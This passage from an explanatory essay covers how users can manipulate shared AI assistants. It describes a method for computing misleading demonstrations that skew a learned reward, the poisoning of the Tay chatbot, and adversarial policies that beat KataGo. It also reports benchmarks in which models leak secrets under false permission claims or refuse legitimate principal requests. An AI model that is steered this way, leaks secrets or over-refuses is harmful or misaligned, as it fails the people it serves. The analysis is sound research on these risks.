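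Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem, like Gibbard's, shows only that certain cases exist, not how common they are. They also noted that hardness disappears when there are few options, because a voter can try every ranking. Four options have 24 rankings, while ten have about 3.6 million.

### Finding a misleading demonstration

Trying everything is less practical if the assistant learns from demonstrations. With four possible moves at each of 40 steps, there are about $10^{24}$ sequences of moves. Fickinger and colleagues nevertheless show that a person can look for a misleading demonstration in polynomial time. Their method is aimed at an assistant that fits a single reward to everybody's demonstrations, and it works as follows:

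1. The assistant describes a demonstration $\tau$ by its feature counts $\phi(\tau)$, such as the hours it spends on the pitch and on the audit. It assumes that people choose $\tau$ with probability proportional to $e^{\omega^\top\phi(\tau)}$, where $\omega$ holds the unknown reward weights.

2. It picks the $\omega$ that makes the $N$ observed demonstrations most likely. At that point the gradient of the likelihood is zero, which means that the feature counts the assistant expects equal the average of those it saw:
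$$\mathbb{E}[\phi] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi(\tau_i).$$

3. Ana wants the left-hand side to equal $\bar\phi_A$, the feature counts of the policy she likes best. Solving for her own demonstration gives her a target:
$$\phi(\tau_A) = N\bar\phi_A - \sum_{j\neq A}\phi(\tau_j).$$

4. No demonstration may hit the target exactly, so she minimizes the squared distance to it.

5. Instead of searching through sequences, she solves for $\rho^t_{s,a}$, the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$. Feature counts are linear in these probabilities. So are the constraints, which require the probability of being in a state to match the probability of arriving there from the step before.

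The result is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. A grid of 30 cells with four moves and 40 steps gives about 4,800 unknowns.

For example, suppose Ana wants the assistant to spend five hours a day on the pitch, and Ben's demonstration spends two. Her target is $2 \times 5 - 2 = 8$ hours. If she demonstrates eight hours, the average is the five she wants, whereas an honest demonstration would give 3.5. In a larger group she has less influence. If nine colleagues each demonstrate four hours, her target is 14 hours, which is longer than a working day. Demonstrating eight hours instead of five raises the average only from 4.1 to 4.4.

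Fickinger and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method on a 5-by-6 grid with three features. Two people each gave one 40-step demonstration. The second person was strategic and had reward weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. The solver balanced the reward from this person's own demonstration against the distance to the target.

The second person did best by being honest when the first person cared only about the first feature. When the first person cared only about the third feature, the solver found a misleading demonstration that served the second person better than the honest one. This is probably because the second person valued the first feature almost as much as their own favourite, so an assistant influenced by the first person would still do nearly what the second person wanted. The third feature was worth nothing to the second person, so they had more to gain by pulling the assistant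 away from it.

The solver only approximates the best lie. Ana ultimately cares about what the assistant does, which is hard to optimize directly, so the solver matches feature counts instead. The polynomial-time result applies to this matching problem and doesn't guarantee that she finds the most profitable lie. But any profitable lie is enough to defeat the protection. Fickinger and colleagues report that the solver needed very little time in a similar grid world, and they conclude that computation is no barrier to manipulation here.

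People can also exaggerate without calculating anything. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its users' messages, and in less than 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by sending it extreme ones.

### How often voters can find a lie

A rule can be NP-hard to manipulate and still be easy to manipulate in most elections. In *Elections can be manipulated often*, Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan (2008) proved that in elections with three options, if every ranking is equally likely, a random voter who switches to a random ranking benefits with non-negligible probability. The theorem covers every rule that treats the options alike and isn't close to a dictatorship, in which one voter decides everything. In the full version, *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*,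 Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) showed that at least one voter's chance of success is no smaller than a constant divided by the number of voters. They also noted that the theorem has no direct bearing on computational hardness, because anyone can try all six rankings of three options.

Later theorems cover more options. Let $n$ be the number of voters, $m$ the number of options, and $\varepsilon$ the share of elections in which the result would have to change to make the rule a dictatorship. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved that for four or more options, the probability that some voter can gain by lying is at least

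$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{10^4\,n^3\,m^{30}}.$$

This again assumes random votes and a rule that treats all options alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the second assumption and proved a bound of $\varepsilon^{15}/(10^{39}n^{67}m^{166})$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the distance from the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate.

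Theorists consider such probabilities non-negligible because they shrink only polynomially. But for ten voters, four options and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first bound is about $10^{-27}$ and the second about $10^{-221}$. Mossel and Rácz say they didn't try to find the best possible numbers, so the true probabilities may be far higher. But a designer can't tell from these theorems how often lying would benefit someone in an office.

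Experiments are more informative. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, wrote a program that either finds a successful lie under STV or proves that none exists. The best earlier method's worst-case running time grew by 62% with each additional candidate. In elections with random votes and a fixed number of voters, the new program's search grew by about 0.8% per candidate. With 128 voters and 128 candidates, it took just under three minutes on average on an ordinary computer of the time.

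Walsh also used votes from real committees, including a university hiring committee and ten teams of scientists who ranked 32 trajectories for a NASA spacecraft. Almost all of the millions of elections in the study were easy for the program. With many voters, it usually proved that a single person couldn't change the result, so the ease of these elections doesn't mean that most were open to manipulation.

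Faliszewski and Procaccia review similar results for groups of liars. Under many rules, a group much larger than the square root of the number of other voters almost always succeeds, and a much smaller one almost always fails. With 100 other voters, the threshold is around ten. For the Borda count, a simple method finds a successful plan whenever one exists, as long as the group can recruit one extra member.

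All these results assume that liars know how everyone else will vote. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) dropped this assumption. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in committees of 5 to 21 people with three to six options. Each network knew its own preferences and only one kind of information about the others', such as which option would win each head-to-head contest. The table shows their results for four rules alongside each rule's worst-case complexity. Minimax is another name for maximin, instant runoff is STV with a single winner, and Nanson's rule repeatedly removes options with below-average Borda scores.

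| Rule | Finding a lie when all votes are known | Networks with limited information |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Polynomial time | Gained a lot |
| Minimax | Polynomial time | Gained little or nothing |
| Instant runoff | NP-hard | Gained little, though lying pays well with full information |
| Nanson | NP-hard | Learned to gain under two of three models of how people vote |

Worst-case complexity does not predict these results well. Minimax is easy to manipulate in theory, but it was one of the most resistant rules in the experiment. The NP-hardness of the last two rules matters only when the number of options can grow. Six options have 720 possible rankings, so a voter who knew all the other votes could try them all. The networks had trouble manipulating the rules mainly because they lacked information.

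### What remains of the protection

Defenders of hardness can still reply that real votes aren't uniformly random, and that the theorems on random votes don't show whether most voters can find a lie that helps them or only a few can. Faliszewski and Procaccia therefore regarded the question as unsettled, although all the work they reviewed suggested that no reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate.

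Another reply is that people may not do the calculation even if a computer could. Blais, Laslier and colleagues, in *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, ran laboratory elections in which people preferred options closer to their own position on a line. People voted strategically when it was easy to see how, as in one-round elections. In two-round elections they relied on rules of thumb, and under STV they voted honestly. This supports the idea that hardness protects against manipulation when people vote unaided. The protection is weaker if Ana has software to do the calculation, and Holliday and colleagues suggest that people might use neural networks for this.

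Designers may gain more from keeping reports private than from making lies hard to compute. Ana needs to know what Ben demonstrated to calculate her target demonstration exactly, but a rough guess also helps her. If she thinks Ben spent three hours on the pitch when he really spent two, she demonstrates seven hours and gets an average of 4.5, which is much closer to the five she wants than the 3.5 she would get by demonstrating honestly.

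### The same standard for hope and despair

Relying on NP-hardness to keep people honest assumes that because some instances are hard, the ones people actually bring are hard too. Concluding from NEXP-hardness that assistants can't serve groups requires the same assumption. A designer may reasonably say that planning Ana and Ben's week is a small problem and that a nearly best plan is good enough. But the same reasoning applies to Ana's search for a useful lie, so the designer can't then rely on hardness to keep her honest.

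If an assistant promises to solve every game, a hostile user can defeat it by choosing a hard one. But a rule that is hard to manipulate only in the worst case gives the assistant little protection, because a user who wants to lie can wait for a case in which a useful lie is easy to find. Protection therefore requires nearly every case to be hard, as in cryptography. Bartholdi and colleagues said they would have preferred such a guarantee, but they thought it was beyond the complexity theory of their day.

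Without such a guarantee, a designer has to look for profitable lies before users do. Finding one proves that the assistant can be manipulated, but finding none is weaker evidence that it can't be, because a better method or more information might still reveal one.

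## Experiments with learned policies

A designer can train an assistant on practice interactions instead of solving the game it will face. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing the assistant's next action based on what it has seen. If the policy works well with real people, it may not matter that nobody could have computed the best policy or an equilibrium. The most direct evidence for this comes from an assistant that serves one person.

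### Building houses with one person

*AssistanceZero* uses a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that only they can see, while an assistant can also place or break blocks. The assistant learns about the blueprint by watching the person. They both earn a point for each block that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose a point for each block that takes it further away. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, counting every location and type of block.

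The developers first tried PPO, a popular algorithm that gradually shifts a policy towards actions that led to higher reward. It failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

Their own method separates guessing the blueprint from deciding what to do. A neural network reads the history so far and produces four outputs: probabilities for the assistant's next action, an estimate of future reward, probabilities for the type of block at each location in the finished house, and probabilities for the person's next action. The assistant then runs a tree search, which simulates possible futures one at a time:

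1. It picks an action for itself, favouring actions that look valuable or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws the person's action from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward from the predicted blueprint.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, uses the network to estimate the reward from there on, and updates the value of the actions that led there.

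During training, the network learns to propose the actions that the search prefers, so later searches start from better guesses.

There are too many possible houses (about $10^{400}$) to go through one by one, but the assistant can still calculate the expected reward for placing a block because the block changes only one location. If a stone block belongs in an empty location with probability $p$, placing one there is worth $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average. At $p = 0.8$ the expected gain is 0.6 points, and at $p = 0.4$ the expected loss is 0.2. The network therefore has to predict only 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten block types in each of 1,100 locations. These don't capture how locations depend on each other, such as whether two walls must match, but the network updates them as the person builds.

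Training the assistant also requires a simulated person for it to work with. The developers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of which included an experienced player as a helper, and compared eight simulated people. Some maximized reward, some imitated the recordings, and some combined imitation with search. The table shows four of them.

| Simulated person | Error in predicting real people's actions | House completed alone after 10 minutes |
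|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximizes reward (AlphaZero, with search) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates and searches | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

Assistants trained with the reward-maximizing models did worst when the developers paired them with other simulated people. Most theory about assistance games assumes that people play optimally, and here training on that assumption made the assistant less useful.

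The developers tested the assistants on houses that hadn't appeared in training. They compared their method with PPO and two kinds of imitation. The autocomplete assistant predicts what the person will do next and acts when it is confident. The imitation assistant is the same network after further training on the experienced helper's actions.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
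|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitates | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitates | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitates and searches | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates and searches | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates and searches | Imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitates and searches | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

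The assistant did just as well when the developers switched off the search after training. The heavy computation therefore happens during training, so the assistant can act quickly afterwards.

Sixteen people then built houses with AssistanceZero. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times, under four conditions in random order: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human helper. They rated the imitation assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If they broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

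The assistant learned a useful policy even though planning against a fixed simulated person is a POMDP. But the policy has no guarantee like the 63% guarantee that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved for short repeated rounds.

The experiment also doesn't show that the method works for Ana and Ben. The simulated person never adapts to the assistant, so the assistant is trained to find a best response to one pattern of behaviour, not to reach an equilibrium. That is reasonable for a builder who shares the assistant's goal and gains nothing by misleading it. If a designer recorded Ana and Ben before they had an assistant, the recordings would show how they work when they gain nothing by exaggerating. Once the assistant arrived, they would have a reason to exaggerate, and simulations based on the recordings would be out of date.

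### Poker and Diplomacy

Programs that play against several people must deal with conflicting interests. Pluribus, a poker program that Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, defeated top players in six-player poker, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). It learned by playing against copies of itself and searched a few moves ahead during each game.

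In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, self-play of this kind can approach a Nash equilibrium, and a player who follows one can't lose on average. This guarantee disappears with more players or partly shared interests. In the yield-or-insist game, suppose Ana's program has learned the equilibrium where she insists, and Ben's has learned the one where he insists. Both programs then insist and both people get 0, even though each program correctly plays its part of an equilibrium. Pluribus succeeded without a theorem that its strategy would work against five opponents.

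Its poker record is also weaker evidence about groups than it looks. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) points out that most players fold after the first round of betting, so many hands become contests between two people. The paper instead uses Liar's Poker, a bidding game in which everyone stays involved until the end.

Diplomacy is closer to office life because the players talk. All seven negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and their promises aren't binding. Meta's program Cicero (2022) played 40 online games against people, scored more than twice the human players' average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. It combined a language model with a planner that predicted what people would do. The planner used the same mixture of imitation and search as the best simulated builders in *AssistanceZero*.

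*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes systems that play variants of Diplomacy at superhuman levels. Researchers have also begun to use language models as players. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned one for the version without negotiation and compared it with Cicero, first with neither program searching for an equilibrium during play and then with Cicero's search switched on.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested chat models with no special training. Each played France in 20 games with negotiation, against six copies of a smaller model. The chat models had error rates of 6–14%. Without negotiation, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2. With negotiation, the gap was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance in so few games. Skill at choosing moves may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model does when players can negotiate.

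All these programs play for themselves. Chips and territory are limited, so a player mostly wins at the others' expense. A program can play such games very well without being able to find the half-day plan that gives Ana and Ben the highest total. The games show that learned policies can cope with several opponents and hidden information, but they don't test whether a policy can serve the other players.

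### What an average score leaves out

A high average score doesn't reveal how well a policy does against somebody who has studied it. Exploitability measures this. In a two-player game in which one side wins what the other loses, the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\pi'} u(\pi',\pi) - v,$$

where $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the opponent's average payoff from playing $\pi'$ against it, and $v$ is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors and chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each. An opponent who chooses at random breaks even. One who always plays paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, so if a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, the program's exploitability is 0.1. In a game like Ana and Ben's, the corresponding question is how much each could gain by switching alone. If both are honest about Thursday, the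 answer is 0.2.

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program exactly. A researcher can instead train an opponent against the program. The amount that opponent wins beyond the value of the game is a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

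The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation and won more than 97% of games against a version with enough search to be superhuman. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move.

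The adversaries beat a program that beats professionals, but they were bad at Go and lost to amateurs. Human experts could learn the ring attack and use it without a computer. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, the attack also works against several other superhuman programs.

Attempts to fix the problem have had limited success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo practised from hand-made positions that showed the attack. In the second, an adversary and a defended program took turns improving for nine rounds. The third replaced the program's convolutional network, which mainly detects local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. In the table, "search" is the number of positions the defended program examined per move.

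| Defence | Against known attacks | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 91% with a search of 512, to a new kind of attack; a later version lost 56% with 65,536, to a ring attack |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost only a few percent with enough search | Lost 81% with a search of 512 |
| Vision transformer | Still lost to ring attacks | Still lost to ring attacks |

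More search helped in some cases. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page from the same project, reports that the adversary with an 81% win rate against the nine-round program won only 4% of games when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two types of network. On 24 recorded games with the ring attack, the combined network lowered the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. The attacker in a recorded game can't adapt to a new defence, so this is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving a freshly trained adversary would be.

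Similar problems arise when more than two parties interact. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) retrained the systems it had attacked, but they failed again when the attackers also retrained and changed in number. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) looks for such weaknesses with less computation by searching for situations in which a policy fails, instead of training a new opponent for each policy.

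The computational hardness of Go doesn't explain why KataGo lost to the ring attack, because people can easily teach novices to defend against it, as Tseng and colleagues note. A policy can avoid such a blunder without solving the game, but KataGo made it despite being far better than any human on average. Theory is even less reassuring when several people's interests partly conflict, since Foster and colleagues showed that efficient independent learners can't always keep their regret low in games with several steps.

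Ana is unlikely to use weeks of computing time to get a better timetable. But if many offices use the same assistant, someone with a copy could look for a trick that works on it and publish the method, which Ana could then use without training anything.

### Language models with several users

Muses-Bench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, is a more direct test of shared assistants. It gives 26 language models three tasks:

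- **Following instructions.** Two to ten users with different levels of authority make requests. The model has to decide which to accept and then carry them out. A chief executive might ask it to halt a project while an engineer asks it to continue.
- **Controlling access.** The model guards confidential information that only some users may see. In some versions, other users falsely claim permission, apply pressure or pretend to be somebody else, for up to ten rounds.
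- **Scheduling a meeting.** The model asks people when they are free and has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend.

The table shows four of the strongest models, with all scores out of 100. The score in the first column falls when a model wrongly accepts or wrongly refuses a request.

| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorized users | Scheduling |
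|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

Models followed instructions less accurately when requests conflicted. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol, and from 86% to 62% for the weaker Claude-Haiku-4.5. Models also protected secrets less well as conversations went on. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

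Scheduling was the hardest task even for the best model, GLM-5.3, whose success rate dropped by about ten points when it had to ask for some of the constraints. Weaker models needed extra rounds to keep track of constraints and question participants. Llama-3-70B often settled on a time before asking for missing information. In one conversation, a participant told it he could only do 11:00 or 14:00 on Wednesday, but it announced that everyone had agreed on 10:30. Yang and colleagues also varied the number of participants from two to 20, and larger groups needed more turns and succeeded less often.

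Computational difficulty does not explain why larger groups do worse, because finding a common free slot is easy. With 20 people and 40 possible slots, a program needs at most 800 checks. The models' main difficulty was keeping track of who had said what. In a control experiment with four models, Yang and colleagues kept the same calendars but let a single organizer speak for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for every model, and GPT-5.2 went from 63.0% to 94.4% when it had all the constraints from the start.

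Other people's presence also affected privacy, but not in a consistent direction. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's privacy score fell by about 20 points over a conversation with several users and by about 7 points over one with only an attacker. GPT-5.2, by contrast, leaked information in 32% of conversations with a lone attacker and in none when legitimate users were present. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's accuracy dropped by 6.7 points when the prompt gave a junior employee the final say, which suggests that the model relied partly on job titles instead of the stated rule.

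A language model also played the users in the access and scheduling tasks. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with a weaker one, scheduling success fell by 3 to 28 points. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an assistant would fail in a real office. Newer models may also do better.

### Loyalty to one side

If Ana and Ben each have their own assistant, each assistant needs instead to stay loyal to the person it represents while it talks to somebody with other interests. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested this loyalty with PrincipalBench, a benchmark of 75 scenarios. In one, an assistant sells a used car for an owner who is asking $15,000 and would accept $12,000, but doesn't want the buyer to know that. The assistant fails if it reveals the lower figure, gives in to pressure or hints that the owner is eager to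 sell. It also fails if it refuses the owner's reasonable requests, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Nine of 13 models failed in no more than 20% of cases, and one failed in 46.0%. The other three failed in 53.6% to 75.3%, mostly because they refused legitimate requests. Li and Shi then wrote a prompt with seven rules, such as treating the other side's urgency as a negotiating tactic. In a single run, it cut Qwen3-32B's failures from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44% to 76%. The prompt could also make a model mistake its own principal for the opponent. In 12 scenarios designed to provoke this mistake, the model refused its principal nine times, but only three times when each message carried a label that identified the reader.

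Li and Shi also tried several kinds of further training, and none made a model good at both keeping secrets and accepting legitimate requests. They conclude that the trade-off is a structural limit. Five failed attempts are some evidence for that, but don't rule out a better method. In Muses-Bench, GLM-5.3 beat Claude-Sonnet-5 both at keeping secrets and at serving authorized users, which is a reason to doubt the limit, although the task was different. Li also works for Pine AI, which sells assistants that negotiate for customers, and the opponents in the benchmark were language models, not people.

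The rules that help a negotiator who is loyal to one person don't transfer to a shared assistant. If Ana and Ben use the same assistant, it can't treat Ben as a stranger whose deadline is probably a bluff, because it works for him too.

### Users who learn what to say

The failures in both benchmarks mostly concern authority, privacy and missing information. These are serious problems for a shared assistant, and an efficient algorithm for PPAD wouldn't fix them. But the benchmarks leave out the strategic problem that makes equilibria relevant. Muses-Bench has fixed rules for whose wishes count. The assistant must resolve conflicting instructions by authority, share a secret only with the users on a list, and count everyone equally in scheduling. Some users lie about their permissions, but they follow a scripted type of attack and don't work out which lie would benefit them most. PrincipalBench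 has determined opponents, but the assistant doesn't have to balance their interests against its principal's.

A strategic user could go unnoticed in the scheduling task. Suppose Ana and Ben are both free on Tuesday and Wednesday, but Ana prefers Tuesday and Ben prefers Wednesday. Ana falsely tells the assistant that she is busy on Wednesday. The assistant schedules the meeting for Tuesday, when both can attend, so the benchmark counts it as a success.

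The Go experiments suggest how to test for this. A researcher could freeze the assistant, give a simulated Ana a preference for Tuesday, and train her to get a Tuesday meeting by sending any message she likes. How much better she does than when she is honest would be a lower bound on how much the assistant rewards lying. Letting Ben learn at the same time would be a harder test, because each person's best message would then depend on the other's.

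## Records of hard group decisions computed in practice

Universities, transplant programmes and a US regulator already use computers to settle competing claims among hundreds or thousands of people. The problems these computers solve are hard in the worst case. One of them, allocating course places, is PPAD-complete, like finding a Nash equilibrium.

### Fake money for course places

Suppose Ana and Ben's company offers training courses with limited places. It could give all employees the same amount of fake money, set a price for each course, and let each buy the set they like best among those they can afford. Nobody would envy a colleague, because anyone could have bought the colleague's courses. If the prices also make demand match the number of places, economists call the result a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

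Such prices may not exist. If Ana and Ben both want the last place on a course and have 100 tokens each, both can afford it at any price up to 100, and neither can at a higher price. Giving Ana 101 tokens solves the problem, because at a price of 101 only she can pay. In 2011 Eric Budish proposed a rule based on such small differences, called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI). Let $z_j$ be the number of places by which course $j$ is too full or too empty, ignoring empty places on free courses. Budish proved that if budgets may differ at least slightly, there are always prices with

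$$\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2} \le \sqrt{\frac{kM}{2}},$$

where $M$ is the number of courses and $k$ the most that one person can take. With 351 courses and $k = 8$, the sum of squares is at most 1,404, as it would be if every course were off by two places. The limit doesn't grow with the number of people.

Budish's proof uses a fixed-point theorem, so it gives no quick way to find the prices. Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2013), in *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium*, proved that finding them is PPAD-complete. They built generalized circuits out of courses, with prices as the variables. To see how a NOT gate works, suppose everyone has a budget of about 1, course X costs $x$, and course Y has 200 places. Suppose also that 400 students want X and Y together or nothing, and at most 100 others want Y. If Y costs noticeably more than $1-x$, none of the 400 can afford the pair, and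 at least 100 places on Y stay empty. If Y costs noticeably less than $1-x$, all 400 buy the pair, and Y is at least 200 places too full. The price of Y must therefore be close to $1-x$ as long as the permitted error is below 100.

A gate's output course can absorb fewer extra students than the gate adds to its input courses. If the gates were connected directly, courses would have to grow from gate to gate, and a loop of gates would need infinitely large courses. Othman and colleagues therefore added a group of courses that copies a price onto a course with room for twice as many extra students.

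*Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) shows that the problem stays PPAD-complete even when budgets are allowed to differ by some fixed amount. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that it also stays hard for the simpler kind of preferences that students report in practice. The problem becomes NP-hard if the errors must be much smaller than Budish's theorem guarantees.

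### Course Match at Wharton

The Wharton School, a business school with about 1,700 students and up to 350 courses per semester, has allocated places by this rule since 2013. Budish, Cachon and colleagues (2017), in *Course Match*, describe its system. Students rate each course from 0 to 100 and can add or subtract up to 200 points for taking two particular courses together. A web page shows them which schedules their ratings put first, so that they can correct mistakes. The computer then works in three stages:

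1. It starts from random prices and finds every student's best affordable schedule by solving an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. It raises the prices of courses that are too full, lowers those of courses that are too empty, and repeats.
2. It takes the course that most exceeds its maximum size and raises the price until at least half of the excess is gone. It continues until every course fits.
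3. It goes through the students one at a time and lets each spend up to 10% more than their budget, but only on empty places.

For spring 2014, seven servers ran for 48 hours, tried two million sets of prices and solved 4.5 billion integer programs. They covered a tiny part of the search space, which would contain about $10^{1300}$ sets of prices if every price were a whole number up to 5,000. The table shows the errors in the solution that administrators chose from the servers' results.

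| After stage | Sum of squared errors | Places too many or too few | Value of the empty places, as a share of all places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 42 | 0.54% |
| 2 | 202 | 86 | 1.13% |
| 3 | 17 | 13 | 0.02% |

Even the first stage did far better than the theorem's limit of 1,404. Wharton then changed some courses at the last minute, and a shorter second run left 0.07% of the value unused.

Students seemed to find Course Match fairer than Wharton's previous system, an auction with fake money. In the auction's last year, 28% of students gave its fairness one of the top two scores on a seven-point scale. A year later, 65% did so for Course Match. But the surveys covered different years of students, and some of Course Match's designers wrote the paper, so the counts of empty places are stronger evidence than the opinions.

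### A faster algorithm and a lie it rewarded

By 2023, Budish, Gao and colleagues could solve their largest real cases in under an hour on an ordinary laptop. These included a business school with several thousand students and around a thousand classes. Their algorithm left no error in any case they tried, although a perfect solution is not guaranteed to exist.

The new algorithm improved on the earlier one through two changes. First, it adjusts all course prices together, even when that temporarily increases the error. The earlier algorithm sometimes adjusted the price of a single course, because this had worked better in 2010 experiments on randomly generated preferences. On real students' preferences, adjusting all prices together worked better, partly because adjusting single prices makes each round of the search slower. This slowdown didn't show up in the 2010 results, which were measured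 in rounds instead of time. Second, the new algorithm makes tiny changes to students' budgets after each price change, choosing those that bring demand closest to the number of places. Choosing them requires solving another integer program, which is NP-hard in general but quick in these cases.

A fast algorithm also let Budish, Gao and colleagues test whether students gain by lying. In theory the gain disappears as the number of students grows, but the formal guarantee applies only when there are far more students than ways to rank all schedules. Ten courses allow 1,024 possible schedules, and the number of ways to rank them has more than 2,600 digits. The researchers instead wrote a program that changes a student's rating of one course at a time and keeps the changes that help. In two of three schools it found almost no profitable lies. The table shows results for the third school, which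 had about 500 students and 50 classes. These results assume that students know everyone else's reports but not the random part of their budgets.

| Rule | Profitable lies found | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| A-CEEI with free budget changes | 21 | 13.5% |
| A-CEEI with a no-envy condition | 15 | 8.5% |
| A-CEEI with a stricter no-envy condition | 1 | 0.02% |
| Harvard Business School's draft, in which students take turns choosing | 107 | 23.5% |

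The ordinary condition ensures that no student envies another with a lower random rank. Suppose Ana wants the last place on a popular course, but wants an independent project even more. The project has unlimited places, so it is free. The algorithm can cut Ana's budget and give the last place to Ben, who ranks lower, because she reported that she wouldn't swap her project for his course. If she claims to prefer the course, the algorithm can't do this under the condition, and she still gets the project. The stricter condition removes this advantage of misreporting by comparing Ana's schedule with Ben's courses plus everything that is free.

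Budish, Gao and colleagues had worked on the algorithm for more than a year without predicting this lie. Their search covers only simple changes to ratings, so students may find lies that it missed. Two of the researchers are founding directors of Cognomos, which sells the system.

### Swapping kidneys

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who would donate one but isn't a medical match. Kidney exchange programmes arrange swaps among such pairs. In a cycle of three pairs, the first donor gives a kidney to the second patient, the second donor to the third patient, and the third donor to the first patient. A donor without a paired patient can also start a chain of transplants.

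Most programmes limit the length of cycles, because they try to perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time and one illness can stop the whole cycle. Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, explain that finding the largest number of transplants takes polynomial time if cycles contain at most two pairs, or if cycles and chains can have any length. With a fixed limit of three or more pairs per cycle, the problem is NP-hard.

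Programmes nevertheless solve it exactly, with integer programs like the one in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). Let $x_c$ be 1 if cycle or chain $c$ goes ahead and 0 if not, and let $w_c$ be its number of transplants. The program is

$$\max \sum_c w_c x_c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \ni v} x_c \le 1 \;\text{ for every pair or unpaired donor } v.$$

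A kidney exchange pool of 200 patient-donor pairs has at most about 2.6 million possible cycles of three. According to *Position-Indexed Formulations for Kidney Exchange* (2016), a solver took less than a second for each matching run in the UK's programme up to October 2014. One fast approximation method in the survey by Barkel and colleagues guarantees only about two thirds of the maximum number of transplants, and results in practice have been much better than that.

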